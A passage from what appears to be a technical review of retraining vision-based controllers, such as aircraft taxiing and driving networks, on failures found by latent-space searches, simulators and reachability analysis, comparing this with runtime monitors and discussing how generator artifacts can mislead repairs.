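| 7 | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.841 |
| 9 | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.654 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.666 | 0.681 | 0.662 | 0.727 |

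On average, the full search raised the reward by 0.060, while random changes raised it by 0.015, a quarter as much. For digits 3 and 4, the difference between the two was smaller than the variation between seeds. The search without the limit did no better than adding nothing, so finding pictures with a high predicted cost wasn't enough by itself.

This is better evidence for the search than the night experiment. The test pictures came from a collection that neither the controller nor the autoencoder had trained on, and the scores measure whole runs. However, the control isn't perfectly matched, because removing the cost predictor also changed how the autoencoder trained. Ren and Majumdar report that the resulting pictures were worse, which may explain some of the gap. Random steps in the same latent space as the full search would have been a cleaner control.

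Another test used pictures of a coloured ellipse, without a random-latent control. When the ellipse was smaller, larger, or in a different position than in training, the full search raised the reward by between 0.047 and 0.073 compared with adding nothing. On the ordinary training pictures, the reward fell from 0.892 to 0.858. That drop is about the size of the variation between seeds, but a drop is also to be expected when a controller spends more of its training on unusual cases.

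In a second task, they searched a latent space of three-dimensional object shapes to train a robot to grasp, and later tested the grasping on a physical arm. They compared this approach with using randomly assembled shapes, an existing set of difficult objects and no added shapes, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the search either.

### Training against every latent code at once

A search finds individual latent codes that cause failures and may miss others. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead train the controller against the whole allowed range of codes. They use a conditional GAN that takes the vehicle's state and ten latent numbers, each between −1 and 1, and produces an 8 × 16 greyscale image. For a given starting state, a verification tool computes bounds on how far the vehicle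 could stray from the centre of its lane over K steps, for any latent numbers in that range.

Training starts with a controller that imitates a conventional steering rule. A copy of that controller, called the anchor, stays fixed. The loss is

L = λ₁L_acc + λ₂(|upper bound| + |lower bound|)/(K − 1)

L_acc, the mean squared difference between the new controller's commands and the anchor's, discourages forgetting. The second term narrows the range of positions the vehicle might reach. If the bounds after 11 steps are 3 metres to one side and 2 metres to the other, this term equals (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5 before weighting. The training acts on the bounds directly, so no image needs a new label. Starting states with poor bounds go into a separate pool, which is sampled more often, and K increases as training proceeds.

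The result is a statement about probability. If the tool verifies |V| of N randomly drawn starting states, then with confidence 1 − δ, the chance that a new starting state is safe for K steps is at least

|V|/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starting states. If all of them passed, the lower limit on the pass rate at 95% confidence would be 1 − 0.03, or about 97%.

The tests covered X-Plane taxiing, lane following in the driving simulator CARLA, and a small physical car. Across 100 random starts of 200 steps each, the controllers earned rewards similar to those of three safe-reinforcement-learning methods and had a substantially higher guaranteed probability of safety.

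The guarantee depends on the assumption that for every image the camera could record in a given state, some latent code produces a nearly identical image. Ma and colleagues argue that enough training data and a sufficiently rich network make this plausible, but they don't report measuring the largest difference between a camera image and the closest generated one. The training bounds and the final check both use the same generator, so the higher probability mainly shows that the controller has become safer, or easier to verify, on generated images. Verification bounds are often looser than the truth, and training can tighten them without changing how the vehicle drives. A copy of the controller fine-tuned on random latent codes would have helped separate these effects, but it wasn't among the three comparison methods.

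### Searches for driving failures in 2026

Later work searches the latent spaces of much larger generators. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) starts from real driving images, finds the diffusion-model codes that reproduce them, and searches nearby codes for shadows and road textures that cause errors in a car's map of the road. A second input keeps the road layout fixed, which addresses an ordinary autoencoder's problem of shifting the centreline. The paper aims to find attacks rather than retrain a controller.

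Several recent retraining studies search explicit descriptions of a scene instead of latent codes. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) varies the settings of a robot's simulated environment and favours those in which the robot usually fails but occasionally succeeds. It then fine-tunes the model on the robot's successful attempts, so it does not need a separate planner to supply correct answers.

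*RiskStage* (2026) generates dangerous traffic scenes and fine-tunes three driving models on mixtures containing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% dangerous scenes. The 0% mixture contains re-rendered versions of the original scenes, and each model trains for the same number of steps on every mixture. This separates the effect of the dangerous scenes from that of training on rendered images. Adding dangerous scenes could reduce collisions for all three models compared with the 0% mixture, and could also improve their driving in ten closed-loop scenarios. The same design would suit a latent-space study, with random codes in place of the re-rendered scenes.

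*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) searches for movements of another vehicle that make a particular driving model crash. A geometric solver computes an escape route to use as the training label and rejects any scene that has none. The search takes about 30 GPU-hours per model and leaves only 50 scenes to render and train on. Before fine-tuning, the driving model DiffusionDrive detected the threat in 95.9% of its closed-loop collisions but failed to avoid it. The study therefore retrains only the planning part of the network. Searching for images that confuse perception would probably have missed most of these collisions.

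## A comparison: retraining on failures rendered by a flight simulator

A controller retrained on generated images may still fail because the generator drew the wrong offset or produced something no camera would record. Retraining itself may also have limits. Failures rendered by a flight simulator help separate these explanations. X-Plane draws each image from the aircraft's coordinates, so the position labels are exact, and the same renderer supplies the training and test images. Problems that remain can't come from label mismatch or generator artifacts.

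A simulator's settings also have names, so a search over them returns each failure as a time of day, a cloud type and a position on the runway. Engineers can change these one at a time to find the cause, whereas a latent-space search returns a vector of numbers and someone has to look at the images to guess what went wrong. However, a simulator search can vary only what the simulator has a setting for.

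### Searching over weather, time and position

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont and colleagues searched for failures of Boeing's taxiing network. At first, Boeing didn't tell the university researchers which images it had trained on, so they couldn't aim their tests at known gaps. The results below come from a copy of the network that they trained themselves after Boeing disclosed its training settings.

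The search covered six parameters: sideways position, distance along the runway, heading, cloud type, rain and time of day. Each run began in daylight, up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off its direction. The aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

Failures were easy to find. In about 4,000 randomly drawn runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Plotting the results against each parameter revealed several conditions in which the aircraft performed poorly. It tracked the centreline badly in the early morning. It also veered off when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, near a crossing runway that hides the centreline and edge markings.

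The controller's erratic performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because the images were bright and the markings visible. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they reran the tests with shadows switched off in X-Plane, the erratic performance disappeared. This test is possible with an image generator only if one latent variable controls the shadow and nothing else.

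### A broader training set of the same size

For the first repair, Fremont's group sampled conditions at random from the same broad range as the tests, without using the failures. They rendered one image per sample and trained a new network on as many images as before. A second version used Halton sampling, which spreads the samples more evenly than random sampling does. The last row of the table shows a later network, trained with extra emphasis on the conditions that caused problems.

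| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Broad, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| Broad, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weighted toward the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from broad resampling. The dataset stayed the same size, so the gain must have come from better coverage of the test conditions. With the Halton images, performance became consistent throughout the day.

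The difference between 82% and 83% is too small to matter, since chance alone would shift a result from 4,000 runs by about 0.6 points. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% is much larger, from about 156 runs leaving the runway to about 24. But the study gives only one result per training set.

These results are a demanding baseline for any failure search. If nearly half of ordinary runs fail, the training data probably doesn't match the operating conditions, and sampling those conditions more widely may fix most of the problem. The random-latent control in a latent-space study therefore matters most when the original controller is this weak.

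### Concentrating on the runway crossing

Broad resampling didn't fix the crossing, so Fremont and colleagues changed the share of training images taken from each stretch. The stretch from 1,200 to 1,600 metres, which includes the crossing, went from 20% of the images to 50%. The first 400 metres, another weak spot, went from 20% to 35%. The stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres fell from 40% to 10%, and because the total number of images stayed fixed, it had a quarter as many images as before.

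The aircraft now rarely left the runway at the crossing, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Elsewhere on the runway, it performed worse than it did with the networks trained on broad samples. The overall pass rate rose by only 3 percentage points, partly because the crossing affects few runs. Starts between 1,350 and 1,500 metres make up 7.5% of the tests, so a perfect repair there could add at most 7.5 points.

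That network started from random weights. Fremont's group also continued training the broadly trained network, which met the requirement in 82% of runs. They enlarged its training set by 20% in three ways and trained for another 20 epochs (passes through the data) each time. More images from the broad range raised the pass rate to 85%. Images from a distribution that a guided search had shifted toward failures left it at 82%. Images only from the crossing lowered it to 73%.

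This is a clear measurement of forgetting on the taxiing task, and the broad images control for the amount of data. Adding 20% gives a mixing share of 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, which is close to the 0.15 that improved the object detector of Dreossi and colleagues without loss on its original test. A mixing share that is safe for one task may therefore be harmful in another.

The crossing images may be unusually harmful because the markings are hidden, which leaves the network little from which to estimate the offset. Training may push it to rely on incidental details of that stretch, such as the shape of the crossing pavement, which don't help elsewhere. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, better labels wouldn't solve the problem, since the labels are already exact.

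### When targeting failures helps

Dreossi and colleagues introduced counterexample-guided data augmentation in 2018, and their results are more favourable to targeting. They took the idea from program synthesis, in which a computer proposes a program, a checker looks for an input that the program gets wrong, and the computer revises the program to handle that input. In their version, an object detector takes the place of the program, and the counterexamples are synthetic road images in which it misses cars or reports cars that aren't there.

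Ordinary augmentation, which randomly cropped, flipped and blurred half of the 1,500 training images, raised the share of detections that were correct by 4.9 percentage points and the share of cars found by 4.5. The 750 randomly sampled counterexamples had raised them by 14.4 and 14.6 points. Halton sampling raised the first by 16.1 points and the second by the same 14.6, but took three times as long to find each counterexample.

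As in Agarwal and Chinchali's tests, the test images were chosen because the original network failed on them, which favours the retrained networks. Even a second detector of equal quality would seem better than the original, because it would fail on somewhat different images. Ordinary augmentation benefits from this too, so the gap of about 10 points between the two retraining methods is more informative than their gains over the original. But each counterexample is a new scene, while cropping and blurring an old picture doesn't add a new car or road, so the new scenes alone could explain some of the gap. The comparison doesn't include a detector retrained on 750 new scenes drawn regardless of whether the original detector failed on them.

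Such a control would probably have done worse here than on the taxiing task. Dreossi's group found only 103 counterexamples in 10,000 random draws, so 750 new random scenes would contain about eight. The taxiing network failed in 45% of random runs, so a broad sample already contained many difficult conditions. Targeting should help most when failures are rare, because most randomly sampled images then show cases the network already handles.

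Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) include the missing control in a driving study, *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They reconstruct street scenes from real camera recordings and insert a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle. The scenes have four difficulty levels, which differ in how much time the driving model has to react. After a shared first round of training, they divide later scenes among the levels evenly, at random or in proportion to the model's failure rate at each level. For example, if the failure rates were 60%, 40%, 20% and 5%, the levels would receive 48%, 32%, 16% and 4% of the new scenes.

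After the same number of training steps, the driving model ReCogDrive planned a collision-free path in 75.1% of critical moments when trained with failure-based shares, and in 69.1% when trained with either even or random shares. It had started at 39.0%, so most of the improvement again did not depend on targeting failures. The test used only 20 base scenes, so the 75.1% is uncertain by about 4 points either way, and the extra gain from targeting is plausible but not firmly established.

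This targeting was also much milder than training on the runway crossing alone. Every difficulty level still supplied some of the new scenes, and recordings of ordinary driving made up 80% of each training mixture. When Luo and colleagues left those recordings out, the model's error on ordinary driving rose by 41.3%, compared with 4.3% when the recordings made up half the mixture.

The training set also needs scenes in which the dangerous event doesn't happen. Luo's group normally pairs each pedestrian scene with one that has the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian. Leaving out the scenes without pedestrians raised the collision-free share to 94.4%, but the model had learned to brake almost everywhere. Its progress in such scenes dropped from 67% to 22% of the distance an expert driver would cover.

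*RESample* (2025) adds some evidence from simulated robot arms. For the same amount of added data, examples near the controller's typical mistakes helped more than examples produced by random actions. But random actions are a weaker comparison than broad resampling, because many of them may lead to situations the robot would never reach on its own.

### Computing the set of unsafe starts

Random runs measure how often an aircraft fails, but they can miss rare failures. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) needed an average of 145 random simulations to encounter one case of the painted strip leading the taxiing network off the runway. They therefore used reachability analysis, which computes every starting state from which the aircraft will leave the runway within a set time.

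The method gives each state x a safety margin l(x). On a runway whose edges are 10 metres from the centreline, l(x) = 10 − |p|, where p is the aircraft's offset from the centreline in metres. The value V of a starting state is the smallest margin along the path that follows. If the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline is 7 metres, V is 3 and the start is safe. If that distance is 11 metres, V is −1 and the start is unsafe.

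Simulating a path from every state would be slow, so the computation works backward from the end of the time window. At the final moment T, V is simply the current margin. One short step Δt earlier,

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), V(x′, t + Δt) }

where x′ is the state the controller steers the aircraft into during that step. The value is the smaller of the margin now and the worst margin still to come. Repeating this step back to the start of the window gives the value of every starting state.

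The calculation needs only one X-Plane image and one steering command for each state. Chakraborty and Bansal collected these for just over a million states, on a grid with 101 values each of offset, heading and distance along the runway. The analysis took about 6.5 hours. They estimated that simulating a run from every state would take 67.5 days.

They also repeated the calculation with perfect estimates in place of the network's. Some starts remained unsafe because the aircraft was too close to the edge or pointing too sharply toward it for the steering rule to recover. Retraining the network can't remove this part of the unsafe set. Another part depends on the camera, which is mounted on the right wing and records less of the runway when the aircraft is right of the centreline. The unsafe set is larger on that side.

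A grid grows quickly with each added variable, so Chakraborty and colleagues instead trained a separate neural network to approximate V for their 2024 study, using the same backward relation as its training target. This let them include time of day and cloud cover as well as the aircraft's state. Because the network only approximates V, it may misclassify starting states near the boundary of the unsafe set.

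### One round of retraining on the unsafe set

Chakraborty and colleagues collected failure images from the unsafe set at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, in clear conditions in the morning and at night. They labelled each image with the aircraft's true position and heading from X-Plane, added the images to the network's original training data, and continued training with the same settings. They had to sample the failure images more often while keeping enough ordinary images to limit forgetting.

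After this one round, the unsafe set was 20% smaller by volume. The network's prediction error also fell by 10% over 125 randomly chosen runs on an Atlanta runway that appeared in none of the failure images. This is encouraging, because merely memorising the Grant County failures would not be expected to improve predictions in Atlanta.

The results were more mixed on the map of unsafe starts at Atlanta. The retrained controller recovered from some starts where the original had failed but did worse in another region, which Chakraborty's group give as an example of forgetting. It also still left the runway where another runway merges from the right, a feature absent from the failures used for retraining. The broadly trained TaxiNet of Fremont and colleagues had similar trouble at a runway crossing. Retraining on shadows and painted strips apparently doesn't teach a network to handle a different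 runway layout.

The 20% figure is hard to attribute to the choice of images because Chakraborty's group didn't retrain another copy on the same number of randomly chosen morning and night images. On Boeing's network, broad additions like these did better than targeted ones. The group also doesn't give a separate volume for the unsafe set at Atlanta, so new failures there may have offset some or all of those that retraining fixed.

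### Selecting failures by error or uncertainty

In the X-Plane comparison, large prediction errors were a poor predictor of closed-loop failure. Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) found in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* that a classifier trained on error-based labels also predicted such failures poorly. Images with large prediction errors are therefore a poor substitute for failures found by reachability analysis, even though reachability analysis takes a lot of computation and these images would be much easier to collect.

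Measures of uncertainty did no better. Chakraborty's group trained five versions of the taxiing network from different random weights and treated strong disagreement as a sign of failure. In one region of unsafe starts, all five agreed on wrong estimates. Near the middle of the state space, they disagreed about images from starts where the aircraft taxied safely. A more elaborate method, which measures how unusual an image is relative to the network's training data, was more accurate but still misjudged many starts on one side of the runway.

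Training on single images can make closed-loop driving worse. Luo and colleagues retrained the driving model AutoVLA on expert demonstrations, which raised its share of collision-free plans on fixed images from 26.1% to 57.9%. But when the model's own plans determined its path, it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, up from 35.6% before retraining. Small departures from the demonstrations probably took it into situations the added images didn't cover.

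Luo's group then let the model drive in simulation and had a rule-based expert supply the correct plan for the situations the model reached. After two rounds of this training, the collision rate was 12.3%. This suggests that a latent-space search should keep images from the controller's own failing runs, labeled with how to recover, instead of only images placed along a good path.

### Retraining compared with a monitor

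Engineers can also add a monitor without retraining the network. Chakraborty and colleagues trained an image classifier on 240,000 images from three runways to recognise images recorded from unsafe starts. Whenever the classifier flags an image, a fallback controller reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second. Normal taxiing resumes when the classifier stops flagging images.

The monitor and fallback cut the unsafe set from 25.75% of the starting states to 14.83%, a 42% reduction. That is about twice the reduction from retraining, but the comparison isn't even because the monitor learned from more runways. An earlier version by Gupta and colleagues used the same slowing rule and reached 18.24%, a 29% reduction.

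The later monitor is more cautious. It flags any image to which its classifier assigns at least a 1.9% probability of leading to a failure, a threshold intended to catch 99.5% of failure images in familiar conditions. Compared with an ordinary 50% threshold, this raised the average share of failure images caught in evening tests from 98.0% to 99.2%, but it also produced more false alarms, and overall accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8%. On a San Francisco runway absent from the monitor's training, accuracy in clear weather fell from 84.8% to 72.3%, so the aircraft would often slow down unnecessarily.

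Some of the 42% may depend on how the simulation treats speed. As Chakraborty's group write the motion model, a steering command turns the aircraft at the same rate at any speed, so an aircraft slowed from 5 to 2.5 metres per second turns twice as sharply for each metre it travels. With a fixed steering angle, a real aircraft's turning rate would fall along with its speed, so slowing down would not tighten the turn.

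The fallback also slows the aircraft gradually. Even if the monitor ran at its full rate of 25 images per second and flagged every one, the aircraft would take 20 seconds to stop, twice the 10-second window used to define the unsafe set. Some starts may count as safe only because the slower aircraft hasn't reached the edge within that window. The group also tested a fallback that steers by a noisy GPS position whenever the monitor raises an alarm. This also shrank the unsafe set considerably, but it requires a sensor that the camera-based controller was meant to do without.

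A monitor's advantage over retraining is that it leaves the controller's behaviour unchanged whenever it raises no alarm. Retraining changes the network's estimates everywhere, even where they were already good, as the new failures at Atlanta illustrate. But a retrained network needs no extra computation during taxiing, whereas the monitor lowered the control rate from 33 to 25 updates per second. The monitor also missed failures caused by yellow lines on one test runway, because none of its training runways had any.

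## How a repair can fit the generator instead of the world

After a repair round, the failure rate found by searching the same generator again can fall sharply while the controller does hardly any better with a real camera. How much of the improvement carries over to the real camera depends on how far the generator's failures overlap with real ones.

### Three groups of failures

A shared failure occurs on both a generated image and a real image of the same situation. If the generator correctly draws a painted strip beside the runway and the controller follows the strip instead of the centreline, retraining on that image addresses a real weakness. A generator-only failure comes from an artifact or a label mismatch, such as an edge line at the wrong angle, and the controller would have handled the real image. A real-only failure comes from something the generator can't draw. Katz and colleagues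 trained their taxiing generator on a clean stretch of runway, so it has no latent code for the kind of runway crossing that caused problems for Boeing's network.

A generator can also omit things that its training data contained. Katz's group trained a small generator against their GAN's discriminator, and it seemed to produce only views of the gaps between the centreline's dashes. A controller that failed whenever a dash was visible would have passed every test in that generator. The group instead used another small generator, which copied the GAN's images.

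Suppose a controller fails on 10% of generated inputs and 4% of real ones, and shared failures account for 1 percentage point of each rate. The remaining 9 points are generator-only failures, and the remaining 3 are real-only. A repair that removes 90% of both the shared and the generator-only failures cuts the generated rate from 10% to 1%, but it cuts the real rate only from 4% to 3.1%, because the real-only failures remain.

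This calculation assumes that shared situations occur equally often in the generator and in the world, and that the repair works as well on shared failures as on artifacts. It also assumes that the repair does not affect real-only failures or create new ones. Other assumptions give very different real failure rates for the same result in the generator.

| Effect of the repair | Generated failures | Real failures |
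|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 10% | 4% |
| Removes 90% of shared and generator-only failures | 1% | 3.1% |
| Does the same and also halves real-only failures | 1% | 1.6% |
| Removes every generator-only failure and nothing else | 1% | 4% |
| Removes every generator-only failure but adds new failures on 1% of real inputs | 1% | 5% |

The real rate could fall to 1.6% if the network learns a general feature. For example, a network that follows the nearest bright line might learn from generated strips to use the runway's edges too, which would also help with yellow lines, which the generator never produces.

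The failure rate on real images could stay at 4% if the network learns to respond to an artifact of the generator. Suppose the decoder leaves a faint grid pattern in dark images, and the network learns to steer more firmly when the pattern appears. Real images never contain the pattern, so the network's steering on them doesn't change. If the network instead learns to steer more firmly whenever an image is dark, it may overcorrect at dusk on real images it used to handle, and the failure rate on real images could rise to 5%.

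### When a failure on a generated image is a real error

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) gives a reason to retrain on generated failures. Most patterns of 128 grey values look like static. Real runway images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible patterns, because only a few things vary between them, such as the aircraft's position and the light. This part is called the manifold. A real camera could record any generated image that lies on the manifold, so a failure on such an image is an ordinary error that could occur in use. Making fewer of these errors is then, in the paper's words, "nothing different than generalization".

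The argument requires the correct label to survive the search. If the classifier f gives the wrong answer on an altered image x̃, the original label y must still be the most probable one:

f(x̃) ≠ y, while p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

If a search changes an image of a 5 into a 6 and the classifier labels it a 6, the search hasn't found an error. Stutz and his coauthors guard against this by training a separate generator for each class, so every code in the generator for 5s should decode into a 5. This method has no direct equivalent in the taxiing task, because an offset can take any value.

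They then train the classifier on the worst images they can find near each training image:

min over w of Σₙ max over ‖ζ‖ ≤ η of L(f(dec(zₙ + ζ); w), yₙ)

Here zₙ is the latent code of training image n, dec is the decoder, and ζ is a change of at most η to each number in that code. The inner maximum is the failure search, and the outer minimum adjusts the classifier's weights w. Search and retraining alternate frequently throughout training rather than in long rounds.

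The first test used letters from 1,000 fonts, which a program shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated. The program defined the manifold of images exactly. Training on images found by search improved accuracy considerably, especially when training images were scarce. It also helped when a trained generator replaced the program. The benefit was smaller on handwritten characters, and it faded on pictures of clothing and faces, which the generators imitated less well.

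For the handwriting and the clothing, they also searched over shifts, rotations and similar changes to the real images, without a generator. The benefit returned and was larger than that from random changes of the same kind, so the weak part was apparently the generator rather than searching itself.

An approximate generator undermines the argument because some of its images could never come from a camera, and a controller's failure on one of those need not correspond to any real error. Even a perfect generator would support claims only about the kind of images it models, and in these experiments the training and test images came from the same source. A generator that matches afternoon runway images perfectly gives good reason to expect that retraining will reduce errors on other afternoon images, but not on images taken at night.

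### Why a search for failures finds generator errors

On the taxiing task, a search for prediction errors measures only the gap between the network's estimate and the requested state, so it picks up the generator's label mismatches along with the network's own errors. If the two kinds of error are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the generator's expected share of the gap is

σ_g² / (σ_n² + σ_g²)

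where σ_g and σ_n are the standard deviations of the generator's and the network's errors. With 0.2 metres for the generator and 0.4 for the network, the share is 0.04/0.20, or a fifth. On an image with a gap of 2 metres, the generator would account for 0.4 metres on average, which is twice its standard deviation. If retraining halves the network's figure to 0.2 metres, the generator's share rises to a half. As the controller gets better, more of what the search finds is therefore the generator's fault.

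This calculation treats the generator as equally reliable everywhere, but a search can move to places where the generator is less reliable. *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal, 2021) describes this problem for searches that maximise any property of a decoded object. In its simplest example, an autoencoder learns to draw handwritten 3s and a search looks for the thickest one. Without a constraint, the search ends at white blobs, which have the most ink but are no longer 3s. A failure search has the same weakness, since a meaningless smear can confuse the network as much as fog does. Stutz and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for good networks, because leaving the manifold should be the easiest way to fool a well-trained classifier.

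*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) measured how many failures still count after people check the images. The researchers searched the latent spaces of autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models for images that a classifier got wrong. Each search started from a correctly classified image and made 25 altered versions of its latent code. It kept the codes that came closest to producing a wrong answer, then combined and altered them again, for up to 250 rounds. Two people judged each failing image.

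The table covers the larger of two step sizes. Each cell gives the number of failures that people accepted as valid images with their original label, out of all failures found.

| Images | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photos of animals and vehicles | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
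| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| Pizzas | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, 363 of the 1,104 failures passed, about a third. The diffusion model did very well on pizzas and very badly on house numbers, so a generator's reputation is a poor guide to its performance on a particular task.

A search can also find more failures but fewer useful ones. On house numbers, the diffusion model produced 66 failures with the smaller step, and 15 of them passed. With a step ten times larger, it produced 95, and only 4 passed. On the small photos, however, the larger step increased the number that passed from 29 to 37.

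The proportions may differ for a runway generator, because these searches stop at the first wrong answer, which often lies near the boundary between two classes, and an offset in metres has no such boundary.

Some searches guard against bad images. Notin and colleagues run the decoder many times on the same latent code, with random parts of the decoder switched off each time. If the results disagree, the decoder probably had little training data near that code. They can reject codes whose uncertainty is above the 99th percentile for the training images. In the digit experiment, the search still found thicker 3s that remained recognisable.

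*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) instead keeps each search close to a randomly drawn code. This matters most in large latent spaces. If a code has 100 numbers drawn from standard bell curves, its length is nearly always close to 10 (√100). A search that ends at a length of 3 or 20 has reached codes that the generator almost never received in training. Neither guard helps when the generator consistently produces an artifact on ordinary codes.

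### Tests that separate a real repair from an artifact

Gowal's group also ran a random-latent control using StyleGAN, a generator whose latent code partly separates coarse features, such as the pose of a face, from fine ones, such as its colouring. They replaced the fine part of each training image's code with either a searched value or a random one, and kept the label.

In one experiment, a simple classifier learned to recognise digits from training images in which each digit had its own typical colour. In the test images, the colours were spread evenly across the digits. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the test images for three versions of the generator.

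| Digits used to train the generator | Random codes | Searched codes |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

Random codes did slightly better than the search when the generator's training digits had balanced colours. When almost all the training digits were red, random codes rarely produced green or blue digits, and the search did far better. This fits the simulator evidence that targeting helps most when failures are rare.

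They also tested on real photographs of faces. A classifier that detects smiles was right 90.2% of the time with ordinary training, 90.4% with random codes and 92.3% with searched codes. Searched codes also did better on three other attributes.

Comparing the repaired network with a control retrained on images from random latents can measure what the search adds, if both are tested on real images. The comparison can mislead on generated test images, because a search that collects more artifacts also trains the network on more artifacts. It also can't reveal failures that the generator can't produce, because both networks learn from the same generator.

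Another way to check a repair is to test the controller on a second generator that played no part in it. If the repair is real, failures should become rarer there too. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tests a related idea with two driving simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which use different physics and graphics. The method multiplies their failure rates for each type of road, so a failure counts only if it occurs in both. The target is a third simulator that closely models a small physical car, so all the evidence comes from simulation.

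On one type of road with three bends, a driving network failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG. The combined failure rate, which is the product of the rates in the two simulators, was therefore zero, and the network had no failures on these roads in the target simulator either. Across six networks, the combined rate tracked the target's failure rate better than either simulator alone in four cases. In the other two, one of the simulators alone tracked it better.

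The earlier example helps explain why it is useful to look for failures that occur with more than one generator. Only a tenth of the failures found with one generator also occur in the world. Suppose a second generator can reproduce those real failures too, and its own artifacts cause failures in 9% of situations, independently of the first generator's artifacts. Artifacts then cause failures with both generators in only about 0.8% of situations. Real failures occur in 1%, so they make up more than half of the failures common to both generators.

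Two generators trained on the same photographs may well share artifacts and gaps. Requiring both to agree on a failure also discards any real failure that only one of them can render. Latent codes don't transfer between generators, so only the physical state and any named conditions, such as rain, can carry over.

Comparing against matched real images is the most direct way to sort failures into the three groups. Katz and colleagues made a similar comparison, using images from the X-Plane simulator in place of real ones. They started the aircraft at nine different offsets and ran the controller once with simulator images and once with generated ones, and the two sets of paths looked similar. A retraining study could do the same from the starting states that failed in the generator, before and after the repair, and count a start that fails with both kinds of image as a shared failure.

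Engineers can also start with a real failure and search for the closest image the generator can produce. If the controller handles that image correctly, the failure probably occurs only on real images. Katz's group ran the same search for every training image to measure the generator's recall.

This test requires real images from the states that fail, which may be dangerous to collect. The match also depends on the quality of the records. A real image and a generated one from the same offset can differ in lighting, so the controller may react differently to them even when the generated image contains no artifact.

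Another test is to leave a condition out of the generator's training and then test the controller in that condition. In the 2022 night-taxiing experiment, the generator had trained on night images, so the gain at night may have depended on them. If a controller improved at night with no night images in its own training set or the generator's, the repair would have carried over to a new condition. A lack of improvement would be harder to interpret, because the generator might be unable to produce anything like night, or the controller might have learned the generator's artifacts.

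This test is hard to run with large pretrained generators. Maryam and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, whose training set was an enormous collection of images from the web. Nobody could plausibly establish that it contained no photograph of a runway at night.

Finally, people can check the labels. In one experiment in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022), a latent-space search started from house numbers showing a 5 and produced 100 images that the classifier labeled as something else. Where two assessors agreed, they accepted 90% of the images as house numbers. Only 9% of the accepted images still showed a 5, so the classifier was usually correct not to label them as 5s.

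The study tried two automatic filters, and both missed this problem. Each tests how well an autoencoder trained on real images can rebuild a new image. Both accepted all 100 house numbers and all 20 images from a similar search on pictures of pizza. The human assessors agreed on only ten of the pizza images, and they rejected four of those ten as not showing any real object.

Human checks work best for things people can name, such as digits or missing cars. They are little help with offsets in metres, and a reviewer might overlook a faint pattern that changes the network's estimate.

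### Repairing the generator instead of the controller

Two studies from late 2026 try to correct the generator itself. Both concern world models, generators that take a camera image and a planned sequence of robot actions and produce video of what would happen next. Developers can train a robot's controller, or policy, inside such a model to avoid many trials on the physical robot.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, found that a world model can move the robot's arm as commanded but show the outcome of a different action. They had the world model Prophet predict the results of five actions from the same starting state. One was the action from a human demonstration, and the others included the same movement at half length and the opposite gripper command. They then measured how the outcomes differed from one action to another, both in Prophet and in a simulator.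 The differences in Prophet were about the right size, but their cosine similarity with the simulator's was only 0.17, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A policy trained in such a model may earn rewards for actions that would fail on a real robot.

To repair Prophet, Zhou's group trained a small add-on, equal to 0.06% of the model's size, to make these differences match the simulator's. It runs only in the first four of six denoising steps, when the outcome takes shape. When it ran in all six, it matched actions to outcomes about equally well but worsened a standard measure of video realism by 62%, compared with 2% when it ran in only four. A control add-on, trained with the outcomes shuffled among the actions, brought no improvement.

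They then tested the effect on a physical robot arm. After fine-tuning Prophet on recordings from the arm, they trained one policy in that model and another in the same model with the add-on. Both policies had the same starting policy, rewards and amount of training. In each of four scenes, they drew 50 object placements at random and ran both policies on every placement, in random order. The operator didn't know which policy was running.

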